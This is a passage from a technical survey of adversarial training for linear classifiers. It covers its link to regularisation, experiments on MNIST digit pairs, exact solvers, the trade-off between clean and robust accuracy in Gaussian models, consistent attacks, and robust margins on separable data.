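Let V be the smallest value of this ratio. Then H + εV‖w′‖_q is never smaller than V, and it equals V at the robust solution. The robust solution therefore also solves an ordinary regularised problem with penalty coefficient εV. Zero weights give a hinge loss of 1, so V is at most 1. The coefficient is therefore at most ε for the average loss, or mε for the sum over m examples, which agrees with the upper limit that Xu and colleagues give.

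For a linear SVM, adversarial training amounts to a form of regularisation. If the attack budget is in L2, it finds a boundary that an ordinary SVM would also find with a suitable value of C. If the budget is in L∞, the equivalent is an SVM with an L1 penalty. Adversarial training adds a way to set the constant, because the defender specifies what the attacker can do and this determines the amount of regularisation. When V is 0, every training example lies at least ε from the boundary and the penalty vanishes. The argument depends on the shape of the hinge loss and does not carry over to logistic regression.

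*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) reports an experiment whose results are consistent with this. It used chemical measurements of wine, which are always positive, and a model of disturbance suited to such data. The SVM had no explicit regulariser, but its constraints had to hold under the disturbances. Varying the size of the disturbances affected the optimal loss and the test accuracy similarly to varying C in an ordinary SVM. The experiment used only one dataset, so it illustrates the effect more than it tests it.

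The choice of norm still matters. Xu and colleagues observe that the standard penalty treats disturbances as equally likely in every direction, and that rescaling the features changes this assumption. For example, the rescaling in Tanay and Griffin's experiment in effect allowed the adversary only very small changes to pixels that hardly vary. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty based on how the data vary, for instance by splitting the training set in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

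### Shifting the data and rescaling the loss

Galloway and colleagues offer a geometric account of how the two methods differ for logistic regression. If d is an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side, its signed score is ‖w‖₂d. Its loss under ordinary training is log(1 + e^(−‖w‖₂d)), and with an L2 attack it becomes

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖₂(d − ε)))

Adversarial training shifts every example a distance ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary and then applies the usual loss. Weight decay instead reduces ‖w‖₂, which stretches the loss curve without moving the examples. When the weights are large, the curve bends sharply at the boundary, so misclassified examples have a high loss and correctly classified ones have almost none. Shrinking the weights makes the bend gradual enough that correctly classified examples also contribute to the loss.

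The table gives the loss for three examples. The first column of losses is for weights of length 10. The second is for weights of length 1, as after strong weight decay. The last is for weights of length 10 again, but with the examples shifted by ε = 0.6.

| Distance d | Length 10 | Length 1 (decay) | Length 10, shifted by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 1.31 |
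| 2.0 | almost 0 | 0.13 | almost 0 |

Decay evens out the influence of the examples, so even the one far from the boundary now counts. Shifting greatly increases the loss on the misclassified example and turns the narrowly correct one into another mistake, but the distant example still doesn't count.

Very strong weight decay makes the loss almost linear over the whole dataset. Every example then has nearly the same influence, and the weights point along the difference between the two class means, which gives Tanay and Griffin's untilted boundary. Very strong adversarial training shifts all the examples to the wrong side of the boundary, and Galloway and colleagues expect a simple model to become unstable there. They conclude that weight decay is sounder because it behaves predictably at every strength, while adversarial training suits only small perturbations.

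The account is helpful, but it holds the length of the weights fixed while the data shift, and in practice training changes that length too. If many examples lie within ε of the boundary, shorter weights reduce the robust loss, so adversarial training also rescales the loss. Galloway and colleagues themselves saw the total size of the weights fall steadily when they trained with ε = 0.25.

The robust loss gives a model no reason to prefer wrong answers, though they also worry that a large ε could teach it to do so as a way to shrink the penalty. For weights of a given size, raising any signed score lowers the loss, so a correct prediction always has a lower loss than a wrong one. At worst, a large ε makes zero weights the best choice, and the model guesses.

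### An experiment on 3s and 7s

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues compared the two methods on the task Goodfellow and colleagues had used, telling handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection with logistic regression. They used the error rates from that earlier experiment as the undefended baseline.

Their main weight decay model started with weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, which already gave a clean error of about 5.2% and cut the FGSM error by 39 percentage points. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a small learning rate and an L2 decay constant of λ = 0.05. They also trained models from random weights for 50,000 steps with much stronger decay, and trained others on FGSM examples recomputed as the weights changed.

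| Model | Strength | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, starting from the class means | λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay, random start | λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay, random start | λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Very strong L1 decay | λ = 32 | not reported | 25% |
| FGSM training | ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Since FGSM is exact here, these figures measure robust accuracy at this budget. The decay constants are not on the same scale as ε. If the penalty were λ‖w‖₁ added to the average loss, any λ above 0.25 would reduce all the weights to zero on images with pixels between 0 and 1, so their program must have scaled the penalty down.

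Weight decay protects linear models more than its reputation at the time suggested. A modest L2 penalty, with sensible starting weights, cut the FGSM error by 40 percentage points and raised the clean error by 2.4 points. FGSM training reduced the FGSM error much further, to 29% instead of 59%, with about the same clean error. Among the models trained with weight decay, the L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty at the same λ, as expected, since L1 is the dual norm for an L∞ attack. The very strong L1 penalty had the lowest FGSM error of all, but without its clean error, one can't tell whether it beat adversarial training or gave up clean accuracy to get that result.

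Galloway and colleagues prefer L2 decay despite these numbers. FGSM training left most of the weights near zero and a few very large, so the weights no longer resembled a 3 or a 7, and changing a small number of pixels fooled the model. Strong L1 decay concentrated the weights in the same way, which is why they distrust its 25% too. They also point out that the FGSM-trained model confidently classified images that looked nothing like digits. The few-pixel attack is the most serious of these objections. The weights looking wrong to a person is weaker evidence, since L∞ robustness requires ignoring any pixel that the attacker can make misleading. At ε = 0.25, a pixel starts to gain weight from zero only if its average brightness differs between 3s and 7s by more than half the full range, and most pixels differ by much less.

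FGSM training reached the same weights from every starting point, including the class means, and adding L2 decay with λ = 0.05 did not prevent it. Galloway and colleagues describe the training as overpowering their careful initial weights. The robust loss is convex, though, so a working optimiser should approach the same minimum from any start. (The weights after 10,000 steps still differed visibly from those after 50,000, so stopping early matters.)

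Training failed at ε = 0.5. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, saying that only noise was left to fit. For an L∞ budget, a simpler explanation is that pixels lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who may change each one by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier, however large, can tell a grey 3 from a grey 7. The formula for the weights leads to the same conclusion, because half the gap between two class averages can't exceed 0.5, so the best weights are all zero. The failure is therefore evidence that the budget was too large, and gives no reason to prefer weight decay. At ε = 0.25, an attacker can't make a pixel that is fully black in one digit and fully white in the other the same grey in both, and training did produce a useful classifier.

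### Does the penalty switch off?

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2014. They wrote that the adversarial penalty can fade once the model makes confident predictions, because it is inside the loss, while an L1 penalty outside the loss keeps shrinking the weights even when every example has a comfortable margin. They therefore regarded L1 decay as more pessimistic. With more than two classes it is more pessimistic still, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, when one perturbation usually cannot be the worst for all of them.

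Goodfellow and colleagues' experimental evidence came from neural networks. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single result from a network of unreported size, and that Goodfellow and colleagues never tried weight decay on the logistic regression model they were discussing. Galloway and colleagues also report that the penalty did not disappear in their experiments.

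The gradient helps reconcile these claims. Averaged over the training set, adversarial training pulls each nonzero weight toward zero with a strength of ε times the average of σ(ε‖w‖₁ − z). It therefore acts like L1 decay with a coefficient that changes during training. If the model gets every perturbed example badly wrong, the coefficient is close to ε. If all the weights are zero, it is ε/2. If the model classifies every perturbed example correctly with high confidence, the coefficient is close to zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues said.

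On the 3s and 7s, the coefficient starts at about 0.125 for very small weights. After training, the model still misclassified about 29% of the perturbed test images, each of which has a factor σ of at least one half. If the training images behave similarly, the coefficient can't have fallen below 0.25 × 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.036, so the penalty weakened at most three- or fourfold. It would have disappeared if ε had been small enough for nearly all the examples to lie beyond the attacker's reach.

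Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the penalty is not guaranteed to fade, and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly. A linear model trained against perturbations of size ε = 0.25 is in that position. Both sides describe the loss correctly for the perturbation budgets they have in mind, but they disagree about which budgets are reasonable for a linear model.

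As a remedy, Galloway and colleagues suggest either reducing ε during training or giving each image its own ε based on its distance from its class average. The second option would avoid training on perturbed 3s that really do look like 7s. But a real attacker can perturb an image near the boundary as much as one far from it, so a model trained this way would no longer minimise the worst-case loss for any single ε.

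### Solving the problem exactly

Experiments like these leave some doubt about whether the final weights minimise the robust loss or whether training stopped before reaching the minimum. A good enough solver can remove that doubt, but there was no fast one in 2022. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) called the optimisation "still quite inefficient" and said special-purpose solvers were needed.

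With an L∞ budget, the loss is hard to minimize by ordinary gradient descent because it contains ‖w‖₁, which has a corner wherever a weight is zero. Training drives the weights of weak features to zero, but gradient steps overshoot and then cross back, so these weights hover around zero unless the steps become very small.

Ribeiro and colleagues remove the corner from the loss by adding a variable t that stands for the penalty:

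minimise over w and t: (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ − t), subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖_q

A smaller t always gives a smaller loss, so at the minimum t equals ε‖w‖_q and the solution is that of the original problem. The loss is now smooth in w and t, and the corner is in the constraint. The method also rescales t to keep the steps in w and t in proportion. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then moves w and t to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an L2 budget, this projection has a simple formula. For L∞, it raises t and moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and any weight smaller in magnitude than that amount becomes zero. Finding the amount takes little more than sorting the weights by magnitude.

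The smooth version has better convergence guarantees. After k iterations, gradient descent with FGSM has a worst-case error proportional to 1/√k. The projected gradient method improves this to 1/k, and adding momentum improves it to 1/k². Reducing the error bound a hundredfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many iterations with FGSM, 100 times as many with the projected method, and 10 times as many with momentum. The new methods also converged faster in tests on MNIST with ε = 0.01, which is far below the ε = 0.25 of the earlier experiments. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of 3s and 7s with an exact solver.

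Ribeiro and colleagues recommend SAGA for datasets with many examples. SAGA updates the weights from one example at a time and uses stored gradients from earlier steps to reduce the noise. For other datasets, they recommend the version with momentum.

They developed a separate algorithm for regression, where the model predicts a number. On the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, it converged in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. They set ε without tuning it to the data, making it just high enough that training on random outputs would normally give zero weights. This rule for choosing the budget relies on the removal of weak features. The model explained 35% of the variance in the wheat trait, compared with 38% for the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty), whose penalty they had tuned by cross-validation. The uncertainty ranges for the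 two figures overlap heavily.

Ribeiro and colleagues' classification method requires a smooth loss, so it covers the logistic loss and the squared hinge loss but not the ordinary hinge loss. With an L∞ budget, however, the robust hinge problem for SVMs is a linear program that standard software can solve. Logistic regression with more than two classes is harder because the worst perturbation no longer reduces to a single penalty on the weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave an exact solver as an open problem. One can instead train a separate two-class model for each class or each pair of classes, but training then no longer uses the exact worst case for the combined classifier.

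## The cost in clean accuracy

L∞ adversarial training removes some features that help classify unaltered inputs, so it can lower clean accuracy. The size of the drop depends on the data, the norm and the budget, and has an exact formula for one simple kind of data.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common, and feature j follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on μⱼ in the positive class and on −μⱼ in the negative class. Within each class, the features are independent. By symmetry, the best offset is zero. The signed score of a random input then has mean μ·w and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the classifier is right whenever the score is positive:

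clean accuracy = Φ(μ·w / ‖w‖₂)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is about 97.7%. The strongest attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖_q, which gives

robust accuracy = Φ((μ·w − ε‖w‖_q) / ‖w‖₂)

For an L2 budget, the dual norm is ‖w‖₂, and the robust accuracy becomes Φ(μ·w/‖w‖₂ − ε). Clean and robust accuracy both increase with μ·w/‖w‖₂, which is largest when w points along μ, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Adversarial training therefore doesn't reduce clean accuracy here, but with unlimited data it doesn't improve robust accuracy either, because ordinary training finds the same boundary.

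For an L∞ budget, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁. Among weights of a fixed length, the best ones maximise Σ(μⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|). Each weight should have the same sign as its μⱼ, which makes its term (|μⱼ| − ε)|wⱼ|. A feature with |μⱼ| below ε can only reduce the total, so its best weight is zero. The other weights should be proportional to what remains of their means:

wⱼ = sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0)

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the same rule. This rule drops the same features as the earlier condition on the gradient, since μⱼ is half the gap between the two class averages. With unlimited data, adversarial training leads to these weights under either the logistic or the hinge loss, because both losses fall as μ·w − ε‖w‖₁ rises for a given length of w.

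Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, a hundred others each have a mean of 0.2, and the L∞ budget is 0.3. The ordinary classifier uses w = μ, so μ·w = 4 + 100 × 0.04 = 8 and ‖w‖₂ = √8 ≈ 2.83. Its clean accuracy is Φ(2.83), or 99.8%. Its weights have an L1 norm of 22, so an attack lowers the mean score by 0.3 × 22 = 6.6, from 8 to 1.4. The robust accuracy is Φ(1.4/2.83) = Φ(0.49), or 69%.

Soft-thresholding leaves a weight of 1.7 on the strong feature and sets the other weights to zero. This classifier has a clean accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and a robust accuracy of Φ(1.7), or 95.5%. Robust accuracy rises by about 27 percentage points, while clean accuracy falls by 2. That drop in clean accuracy raises the clean error rate about tenfold, from 0.23% to 2.3%.

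The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. The ordinary classifier's clean accuracy is 99.8% in every row.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary classifier, robust accuracy | Soft-thresholded classifier, clean accuracy | Soft-thresholded classifier, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 0.2 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 69.0% | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 38.9% | 97.7% | 94.5% |

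At a budget of 0.1, the weak features keep half their means, and clean accuracy drops by about 0.1 percentage points. At a budget of 0.2, their means reach zero, and the drop stays at 2 percentage points until the budget reaches 2, when the strong feature's mean also reaches zero.

A defender can also accept less robustness in exchange for higher clean accuracy. If each weak feature has 2% of the strong feature's weight, instead of 10% as in the ordinary classifier, clean accuracy is 99.1% and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is 92.9%. Clean accuracy is then 1.3 points higher than the soft-thresholded classifier's, and robust accuracy is 2.6 points lower.

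*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves that, for two Gaussian classes and an L∞ attack, no classifier has higher robust accuracy than the best linear one.

An L1 attack changes the feature with the largest weight, so the best defence is to rely less on the strong feature. With an L1 budget of 1.5, the best weights are 0.5 on the strong feature and 0.2 on each weak one. These weights lower clean accuracy from 99.8% to 99.2% and raise robust accuracy from 96.1% to 98.0%. L∞ training would do the opposite and discard the weak features, so the loss in clean accuracy comes from different features depending on the norm.

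### The argument that the conflict is inherent

One might hope that more data or a better training method would remove the cost. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data nothing can. Their example resembles the earlier one with 10,000 weak features, whose means are ±0.03, but adds one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Their argument has four premises:

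1. The strong feature is hard to attack but sometimes wrong.
2. The weak features are nearly useless one at a time but almost perfect together.
3. The attacker can shift every weak feature by twice its mean, here 0.06, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the other class.
4. The input contains no other information that is both accurate and hard to attack.

After the attack, a positive input whose strong feature is right has weak features that look negative, so the classifier cannot distinguish it from a clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of them, so it must classify at least four-fifths according to their weak features. It therefore misclassifies at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is right.

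A classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At a clean accuracy of 95%, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. The limit applies to every classifier, because the proof does not depend on the model being linear, the training method or the amount of data.

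Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training method determines whether a linear SVM sacrifices clean or robust accuracy. With slightly stronger weak features (a mean of at least 0.04 if there are 10,000 of them), ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training drops the weak features and gives 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but small changes to them weaken or remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose the attacker can shift each weak feature by only 0.01, a third of its mean. A classifier that adds up the weak features then has 99.9% clean accuracy and Φ(2) = 97.7% robust accuracy, which beats the strong feature on both measures. A strong feature that was always right would also remove the conflict, because a classifier could use it alone without losing any clean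 accuracy.

The number of weak features matters just as much. A classifier that uses only a hundred of them, each with the same mean of 0.03, labels just 62% of inputs correctly. They could almost never outweigh a strong feature that is right 95% of the time, so dropping them barely lowers clean accuracy.

The weak features must also be close to independent. If every pair of the 10,000 features had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, the noise they share would not average out, and the accuracy of the sum would fall from 99.9% to about 62%. Neighbouring pixels in an image are far more strongly correlated than that, which is also why Tanay and Griffin could enlarge images without making an SVM more fragile. The argument fits data with many separate weak features better than data that repeats the same feature many times.

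One objection to the claim that accuracy and robustness conflict is that people achieve both when they classify images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may still depend on brittle features and so lose accuracy without them. The second reply is reasonable, but in making it they give up the claim that the conflict is in the data and claim only that current models face one.

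### Uneven classes and uneven variances

L2 robustness was free in the Gaussian model because the classes were equally common and every feature had the same variance. Dobriban and colleagues drop the first assumption. If a fraction π of the inputs are positive, the most accurate classifier predicts the positive class when μ·x exceeds q/2, where q = log((1 − π)/π). The most robust classifier predicts it when

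μ·x > (q/2) / (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)

provided that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖₂. The weights point in the same direction, but the boundary moves towards the rarer class. An L2 attack in effect brings the two class means closer together by ε each, so the features count for less and the frequency of each class counts for more. With equal classes q is zero, and the boundary does not move.

In one of their examples, μ has length 1, a fifth of the inputs are positive and the budget is 0.5. The formulas give these figures:

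| Classifier | Threshold for μ·x | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

Adversarial training raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The loss in clean accuracy is entirely in the rare class, where the robust classifier misses almost two-thirds of clean examples. Much of the apparent robustness comes from ignoring this class, since a rule that always predicted the common class would score 80% on both clean and robust accuracy. If the classifier is meant to detect the rare class, overall accuracy doesn't show most of the harm.

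Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier on these data, some linear classifier has clean and robust accuracy at least as high. Changing the model, the training method or the amount of data therefore cannot remove the conflict between the two accuracies.

With three classes, the effect can be more abrupt. When one class lies between the other two, the classifier predicts it in a band between two parallel boundaries. If the band is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push every input in it across a boundary, so the band adds no robustness and only takes space from the neighbouring classes. The most robust classifier of this form therefore either gives the middle class a band wider than 2ε or never predicts it. As a result, a tiny change in the class frequencies can make the classifier stop predicting the middle class altogether.

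Uneven variances also make L2 robustness reduce clean accuracy, even when the classes are equally common. Suppose the first feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The features are equally informative because each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate weights are (2, 40), with a clean accuracy of 99.8%. Because the second weight is large, an L2 attack with a budget of 0.2 reduces robust accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 97.7% clean accuracy and 96.4% robust accuracy. The more accurate classifier is badly tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, but here the tilt comes from real information instead of overfitting, so removing it lowers clean accuracy.

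### Exact results for finite data

The formulas so far assume that training finds the best weights, but in practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of examples. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) derive the accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and features are both very large and their ratio is fixed. The data again come from two Gaussian classes. The results are exact in this limit, whereas most earlier work gave only bounds or assumed a simpler loss.

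The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on whether some linear classifier gets every training example right even after the worst perturbation. If one does, L2 training leaves clean accuracy unchanged, while L1 and L∞ training lower it. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) proves that in this case L2 training with an equal budget for every example produces the ordinary maximum-margin boundary. If no classifier gets every perturbed example right, L2 training raises clean accuracy. L∞ training also raises it at first as the budget grows, then lowers it once the budget passes a point that depends on the ratio of examples to features.

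Clean accuracy can therefore fall, rise and fall again as the L∞ budget grows, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot a case where it does. The first fall and the rise are consistent with the change from separable to non-separable data, and the last fall is consistent with the loss of informative features. An experiment at a single budget could show lower, higher or unchanged clean accuracy on the same data, depending on the budget chosen.

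L2 adversarial training can improve clean accuracy because it acts as regularisation. Ordinary training on limited data fits some noise, which pulls the weights away from the best direction. L2 training pulls them back towards the difference between the class means, which estimates the best direction when all the variances are equal. The Gaussian model with equal variances therefore favours L2 training, and data with very uneven variances may not show the same gain.

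Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, consider a different kind of data. The inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution, and a hidden weight vector determines the labels, with or without noise. The attacker's budget is a generalised L2 budget that may be larger in some directions than in others. (Earlier work by Taheri and colleagues, in 2023, dealt with ordinary L2 attacks.)

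If all the features have the same variance and the same exposure to attack, adversarial training makes hardly any difference once data are plentiful. Tanner and colleagues prove that its effects on clean and robust error shrink at least as fast as the ratio of features to examples. The choice of training budget then hardly matters, and careful tuning cannot improve on ordinary training.

Adversarial training matters when features differ in robustness. Tanner and colleagues study two groups of features that are equally useful for clean classification, one more robust than the other. Protecting the fragile group more strongly raises the clean error but reduces the number of correct predictions that an attack can overturn. The robust error combines the two, so it sometimes falls and sometimes rises. Protecting all features equally works well, because the fragile features respond most to protection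 and the robust ones already have more margin than they need.

A classifier can be defended against attacks in some directions without losing clean accuracy. When the attacker's budget lies mostly in directions perpendicular to the hidden weights, a large enough training budget lowers robust error to the level of clean error. Those directions have no bearing on the label, and an ordinary classifier puts weight on them only because its training data are noisy. If the attacker can instead move inputs along the hidden weights, each increase in protection also weakens the signal. There is then one best training budget, which the defender has to find by tuning.

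Defending against one attack can unavoidably lower clean accuracy, while defending against another attack on the same data does not. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi mention published examples in which the best classifier for unlimited data is also robust, and clean and robust accuracy conflict only when data is limited. They leave open what the best possible combination of clean and robust accuracy is for a given ratio of examples to features, and whether any form of adversarial training achieves it.

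### Attacks that change the true class

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the original label, even if the perturbation has changed the correct answer. In an extreme case, at ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey image. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, distinguish such cases from attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged. They assume that a true score determines the probability of each label, and they call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score.

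When both the true score and the model are linear, with weights w* and w, a consistent perturbation must satisfy w*·δ = 0, so it can use only the part of w perpendicular to w*. With an L2 budget of ε, the most it can lower the model's score is ε‖w‖₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and w*. At 30°, a consistent attacker can lower the score exactly as much as an unrestricted attacker with half the budget. At zero, consistent attacks are impossible, because any perturbation that leaves the true score unchanged also leaves the model's score unchanged.

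For other norms, the limit is ε times the minimum of ‖w − νw*‖_q over all real ν. Setting ν to zero gives the ordinary dual norm, ‖w‖_q, so a consistent attacker is never stronger than an unrestricted one. Keeping ‖w‖_q small therefore limits consistent attacks too, which is a reason to penalise it even if only those attacks matter.

The definition of a consistent attack is strict enough to exclude some attacks that preserve the true class. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), the model's weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0). An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can move the input to (0.2, −0.6), where the model's score is −0.2 and the true score is 0.2. The model is now wrong and the true class hasn't changed, but the attack isn't consistent because the true score fell from 1. A consistent attack on this input needs a budget of 1.33. Counting only consistent attacks therefore understates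 the harm from attacks that preserve the class, while ordinary robust accuracy overstates it.

This distinction reverses the ranking of the two classifiers in the 101-feature example. The true score there is μ·x, because the probability of the positive class depends only on μ·x. The ordinary classifier uses exactly these weights, so its accuracy stays at 99.8% under consistent attacks. Its robust accuracy drops to 69% only because of perturbations that change the true score.

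The soft-thresholded classifier uses only the strong feature. An attacker can lower that feature by 0.3 and raise each weak feature by 0.03, which leaves the true score unchanged (2 × 0.3 = 100 × 0.2 × 0.03). A consistent attack can therefore lower this classifier's accuracy as much as an unrestricted one, so its accuracy under attack stays at 95.5%. By this measure, adversarial training makes the model less accurate and less robust.

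The right measure depends on whether changing the features can change the true label. If the label is a property of the features themselves, such as which digit an image shows, a large enough change to the features changes the true class. The defender should then choose a smaller budget or accept that some predictions counted as errors are correct. But a spam email reworded to look legitimate is still spam, even if its word counts are now more typical of legitimate mail, so ordinary robust accuracy is the appropriate measure for a spam filter.

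Tsipras and colleagues' argument depends on the same choice. Their attacker makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so anyone who saw only the altered input would be right to choose that class. The conflict is a serious problem if the label belongs to an object that the attacker has disguised, but much less serious if the attacker has in effect turned the input into an example of the other class.

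Vilucchio and colleagues also find that consistent attacks weaken faster than unrestricted ones as training data increase, since more data bring w closer to w*. Consistent attacks remain possible in this model, because even the best possible estimate from limited data leaves some angle between w and w*.

### Measured costs on digits

Tsipras and colleagues tested their account with a linear classifier that distinguishes 5s from 7s in MNIST, using the logistic loss and an L∞ budget of 0.2.

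| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 13.7% | 92.1% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.1% | 76.1% | 70.1% | 74.7% |

The test figures for adversarial training cannot be right, because the robust accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy. The 22-point drop in clean accuracy they imply is therefore too unreliable to quote. The training figures are at least consistent with each other. They show clean accuracy falling by 4.3 points and robust accuracy rising by 62 points, but they don't measure accuracy on new images.

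Galloway and colleagues provide better evidence. In their experiment on 3s and 7s, clean test error rose from 1.6% to about 4% at ε = 0.25. Both experiments are consistent with the Gaussian model, in which a linear classifier can become much more robust while losing a few points of clean accuracy. But both use large perturbation budgets on images that are almost entirely black and white, where a few pixels differ strongly between the classes. Clean accuracy could fall much more on data without such strong features.

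As predicted, the ordinary classifier for 5s and 7s gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With few enough pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training had.

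That last result suggests that much of the benefit of L∞ training on this task comes from choosing features, which a defender can do more easily by other means. It does not show that adversarial training is worse in principle, because training minimises the robust logistic loss rather than maximising robust accuracy, and the optimiser may also have stopped short of the minimum.

The same paper's clearest examples of adversarial training with no loss of clean accuracy come from convolutional neural networks trained on all ten digits. Ordinary training gave 99.31% clean accuracy. L∞ training gave 99.36% at a budget of 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. L2 training gave 99.41% at a budget of 0.5 and 97.79% at 2.5. The gains at small budgets are too small to mean much, but the losses at large ones are clear. Including unaltered images in each batch recovered most of the lost clean accuracy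 at the largest budgets but usually reduced robust accuracy, much as the intermediate weights did in the 101-feature example.

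## Separable data and small training sets

Adversarially trained linear classifiers still misclassified about a quarter of the perturbed images of handwritten digits. But when a training set has fewer examples than features, some linear classifier can nearly always label all of it correctly. If the perturbation budget is also small enough, some linear classifier can label every example correctly even after the worst perturbation, and the data are called robustly separable.

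On such data, some weight vector w gives every example a positive robust score, z − ε‖w‖_q. Scaling up w always lowers the robust logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the norm of the weights, and the classifier it learns depends on the direction they settle into.

### The largest robust margin

For large scores, the logistic loss on an example is close to e^(−s), where s is its robust score. An example with a score of 10 then has about seven times the loss of one with a score of 12, and as the weights grow, the lowest scores dominate the total. Gradient descent therefore turns the weights towards the direction with the largest robust margin. With no offset, this direction solves

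maximise over ‖w‖₂ = 1: minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_q

Unlike the logistic loss, an SVM's hinge loss is exactly zero once every robust score reaches 1, so gradient descent stops at whatever weights it has by then. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on ‖w‖₂ selects the same direction as the logistic loss.

For an L2 attack, the answer takes two lines:

1. The dual norm is ‖w‖₂, which equals 1, so the robust margin is minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε.
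2. Since ε is the same for every w, the direction with the largest robust margin is also the one with the largest ordinary margin.

Long L2 adversarial training therefore produces no new classifier, as Salehi and Hassibi found. This argument holds only when the classifier has no offset. Gradient descent treats an offset as one more weight, so the relevant length is that of w and b combined, while the attack penalty depends only on w. The penalty then varies between candidates, and L2 training can move the boundary.

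For an L∞ attack, the penalty is ε‖w‖₁, which can differ between weight vectors of the same L2 length. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give an example with two points of the same class, A = (1/2, 1/4) and B = (1/2, 1/2), and an attack budget of 1/4. Without an attack, A has the lower score whenever the weights are positive, so the best direction is that of A, (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0.45).

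With positive weights, the worst attack subtracts 1/4 from both features. It moves A to (1/4, 0) and B to (1/4, 1/4), so the robust scores are w₁/4 for A and (w₁ + w₂)/4 for B. A again has the lower score, which depends only on w₁. A negative w₂ would lower both scores. The best direction is therefore (1, 0), which ignores the second feature.

This change raises the robust margin from 0.224 to 0.25 and lowers the ordinary margin from 0.559 to 0.5. The smallest L∞ perturbation that brings A to the boundary grows from 0.417 to 0.5.

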